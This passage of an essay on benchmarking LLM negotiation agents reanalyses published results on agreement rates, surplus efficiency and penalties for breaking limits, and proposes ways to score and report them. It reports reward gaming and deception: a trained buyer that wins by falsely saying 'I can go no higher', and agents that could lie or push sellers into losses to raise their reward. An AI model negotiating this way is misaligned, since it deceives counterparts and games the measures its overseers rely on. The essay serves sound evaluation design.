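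Imitation raised the share per deal in every row, often to nearly double. It lowered the agreement rate in every row except the 8B buyer's. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes and left the models close to where they had started. (The paper's text gives lower agreement rates for the original 8B buyer, but the changes it reports match the table.)

### Testing the explanation

According to Bergemann and colleagues, reinforcement learning taught the models to close deals and undid the selectivity they had learned by imitation because of how it rewarded them. A model could earn a reward by closing a deal but never by walking away, and it was penalized no more for accepting a bad deal than for rightly refusing one.

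We can test this account by multiplying each agreement rate by the share per deal. The result is surplus efficiency, which equals the average utility reward in feasible cases, apart from a few deals outside the zone. The table shows surplus efficiency for the original model and for the model after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The models never trained against o3-mini.

| Model and role | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
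|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 0.16 → 0.35 → 0.14 | 0.07 → 0.29 → 0.08 |
| 8B seller | 0.26 → 0.43 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.37 → 0.18 |
| 14B buyer | 0.23 → 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.12 → 0.24 → 0.12 |
| 14B seller | 0.38 → 0.29 → 0.40 | 0.31 → 0.25 → 0.36 |

In six of the eight comparisons, reinforcement learning lowered the utility reward it was supposed to raise. A model that maximised this part of the reward would have kept the behaviour it had learned by imitation. The 8B buyer fits the researchers' explanation worst, because its agreement rate also fell. Only the 14B seller behaved as they describe, and closing more deals was the right change for it, since imitation had made it so selective that it earned less than it had before imitation training.

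The explanation fits loss-making deals better. After imitation, the 8B seller sold at a loss in 0.5% of no-deal cases against GPT-4.1 and 0.25% against o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, the rates rose to 4.0% and 6.5%. These sales earned no more reward than an impasse, but a model that had learned to close deals in feasible cases could also close them here without losing reward. The 14B seller did not develop this problem.

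Something else must have caused most of the lost surplus. Gains on the other parts of the reward could have offset the loss, though the 8B buyer would have needed about 0.21 more from them against GPT-4.1. Separate scores for each part would show whether this happened. The training may also have gone wrong for technical reasons. According to the paper's appendix, deals were rare early in the reinforcement stage and limit violations initially exceeded 30%. This is strange because the models had just learned to close at least half of their feasible cases against the same opponent with almost no violations.

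### Training with a penalty for broken budgets

Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit. Liu and colleagues used one when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products. The buyer received a reward equal to its share of the surplus for a deal within its budget, zero for an impasse, and −1 for offering more than its budget. A deal in a no-deal case, where the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget, also received −1, however small the loss, because the seller never sold below its cost and the formula capped losses at −1.

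| Buyer | Agreement rate, feasible cases | Share per deal | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.4% | 0.24 | 10.35% |
| After training | 92.0% | 0.84 | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 91.8% | 0.44 | 0.00% |

In this study, reinforcement learning raised both agreement and surplus, as we would expect if a better reward were the solution. But the model, the opponent and the training method also differed from the other study, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty. A cleaner test would repeat Bergemann and colleagues' second stage, changing only the penalty.

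The agreement rate would have been a poor guide during this training, because most of the improvement came after it fell. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Between steps 12 and 20, sellers kept walking away and the agreement rate fell to its lowest point. The buyer then moderated its offers. From step 30 it became aggressive again, but now closed about 90% of feasible cases.

Choosing by agreement rate would also have favored the wrong buyer against a tougher seller, GPT-5.4. The trained buyer closed 75.0% of the cases and GPT-5.4 as a buyer closed 91.4%, but the trained buyer earned more. How much more is uncertain, because the paper reports 0.408 as both its average reward and its share per deal, and these can't be equal if a quarter of the cases earned zero. If 0.408 is the share per deal, the trained buyer's surplus efficiency was about 0.31, compared with 0.17 for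 GPT-5.4.

In one example, a bottle of cologne cost the seller $23.24 and the buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, announced $56 as its maximum and paid it, so it reached an agreement quickly but gained nothing. After training, it opened at $10, rose to $25 and then offered $30, saying "I can go no higher". The seller accepted. The buyer took 79% of the surplus with the help of a false statement, which the reward did not penalize.

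### Where agreement rate is a sound measure

When every case is feasible and the parties negotiate only over price, any deal within the zone of possible agreement realises the whole joint surplus. If the zones are equally wide, the agreement rate equals the share of the available joint surplus that the parties realise. If the widths differ, the evaluator can calculate that share by weighting each case by the width of its zone. A low agreement rate in such a test means that the parties failed to realise much of the available surplus, and the evaluator can measure this loss without knowing how they split the gains.

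The agreement rate also catches a failure that the share per deal hides, as it did when imitation made the 14B seller too selective.

Quick agreement doesn't necessarily mean weak bargaining. In one negotiation from Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B was selling with a minimum price of 43.6 to a buyer with a maximum of 72.7. It opened at 75, came down to 68 and closed in the second round with 84% of the surplus.

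### Comparing the remedies

The three imaginary buyers show how much the choice of score matters:

| Score | Closer | Selective | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deals | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Buyer's gain plus 50 per deal | 4,560 | 4,200 | 2,550 |
| Average of raw agreement rate and share per feasible deal | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Buyer's gain, impasse at zero | −440 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| Buyer's gain minus 40 per broken limit | −1,840 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
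| Joint surplus | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Surplus efficiency, if no false agreements | Fails | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The third row is a composite score that averages several measures. It ranks the Holdout first and ties the Selective with an agent that loses money, because averaging lets a good result on one measure make up for a terrible result on another. Multiplying the feasible agreement rate by the share per deal avoids this, because an agent that does very badly on either one gets a low score.

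For an agent that works only for the buyer, the natural reward is the buyer's gain, with no deal scored as zero. The agent can raise this reward by lying or by getting the seller to accept a loss. If the Selective agent persuaded the sellers in the 35 no-deal cases to accept 70, its total would rise from 1,200 to 1,550, and each of those sellers would lose 30.

Measuring the gain as a share of the surplus creates another loophole when an agent can choose its counterpart. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller that talks to several buyers in private but has too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. It found that general-purpose models tended to focus on the highest early bid instead of looking for the buyer with the most to spend. Suppose a seller with a cost of 60 gets 70 from a buyer who can pay no more, while another buyer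 would have paid up to 120. The seller has reached agreement and taken 100% of the surplus available from its buyer, but only 10 of the 60 available in the market, so the evaluator should divide its gain by 60.

Penalties for broken limits matter most when the score also includes a bonus for reaching agreement. The penalty should be at least as large as the bonus, so that even a deal that loses a penny scores below an impasse. An agent can still collect the bonus without penalty by paying its exact limit every time, but its principal gains nothing from those deals. It can also exploit a limit that leaves out a cost, such as the overhead in the resale version of TERMS-Bench.

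Joint surplus suits a marketplace or a mediator that serves both sides. It removes the reward for drawing a counterpart into a bad deal, since the counterpart's loss counts in full. But it doesn't depend on the price, so a Closer that learned to walk away from no-deal cases would reach the maximum of 2,600 while still paying 96 in every feasible case. Its principal would gain only 260, compared with 1,200 from the Selective.

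The remaining remedy is to set pass-or-fail conditions and rank only the agents that meet them. Zhu and colleagues do something similar by assigning a utility of minus infinity to outcomes that a party will not accept under any circumstances. That works for a single deal but not for an average, because an agent that agreed to such an outcome once in 10,000 negotiations would score the same as one that did so every time. A limit on how often an agent may agree to such outcomes distinguishes between the two.

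The five-party games of Sarker and colleagues show how much such a condition can change a ranking. GPT-5.4-Mini had the two highest consensus rates, with and without reasoning, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 94.5%. If a model fails when more than 1% of its agreements leave a party below its own threshold, both versions of GPT-5.4-Mini fail and DeepSeek ranks first. If no such agreements are allowed, DeepSeek fails too, probably because of a single agreement, and Gemini-2.5-Flash ranks first with a consensus rate of only 47.0%.

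A very strict maximum for the false agreement rate can make the ranking depend on one unlucky game, while a small test can let a bad agent pass. An evaluator needs about 300 no-deal cases without a false agreement to show that the rate is below 1% (at 95% confidence). An agent can also pass by walking away from everything, so the conditions should include a minimum for the feasible agreement rate. A minimum of 80% would exclude the Holdout. Developers can still tune an agent to fall just within each limit, especially if they have seen the test cases, so the evaluator should keep some cases secret.

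### What to report

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* prints its measures of agreement, speed and efficiency side by side. A fuller report would contain these lines, along with any pass-or-fail conditions and the date on which the evaluator set them:

| Measure | Cases to include | Details to state |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible agreement rate | All feasible cases | Number of cases and width of the zones |
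| False agreement rate | All no-deal cases | Whose limit the deal broke, the average loss, and attempts that the other side refused |
| Surplus efficiency for each side | All feasible cases, with impasse at zero | Roles and counterparts |
| Joint surplus | All cases | The best possible total and the result of a random acceptable deal |
| Capped time to agreement | All feasible cases | Unit, deadline and cost per round |
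| Satisfaction | Principals and counterparts, with or without a deal | Response rate and when the survey took place |
| False statements and pressure | All negotiations | Which moves the rules allowed |
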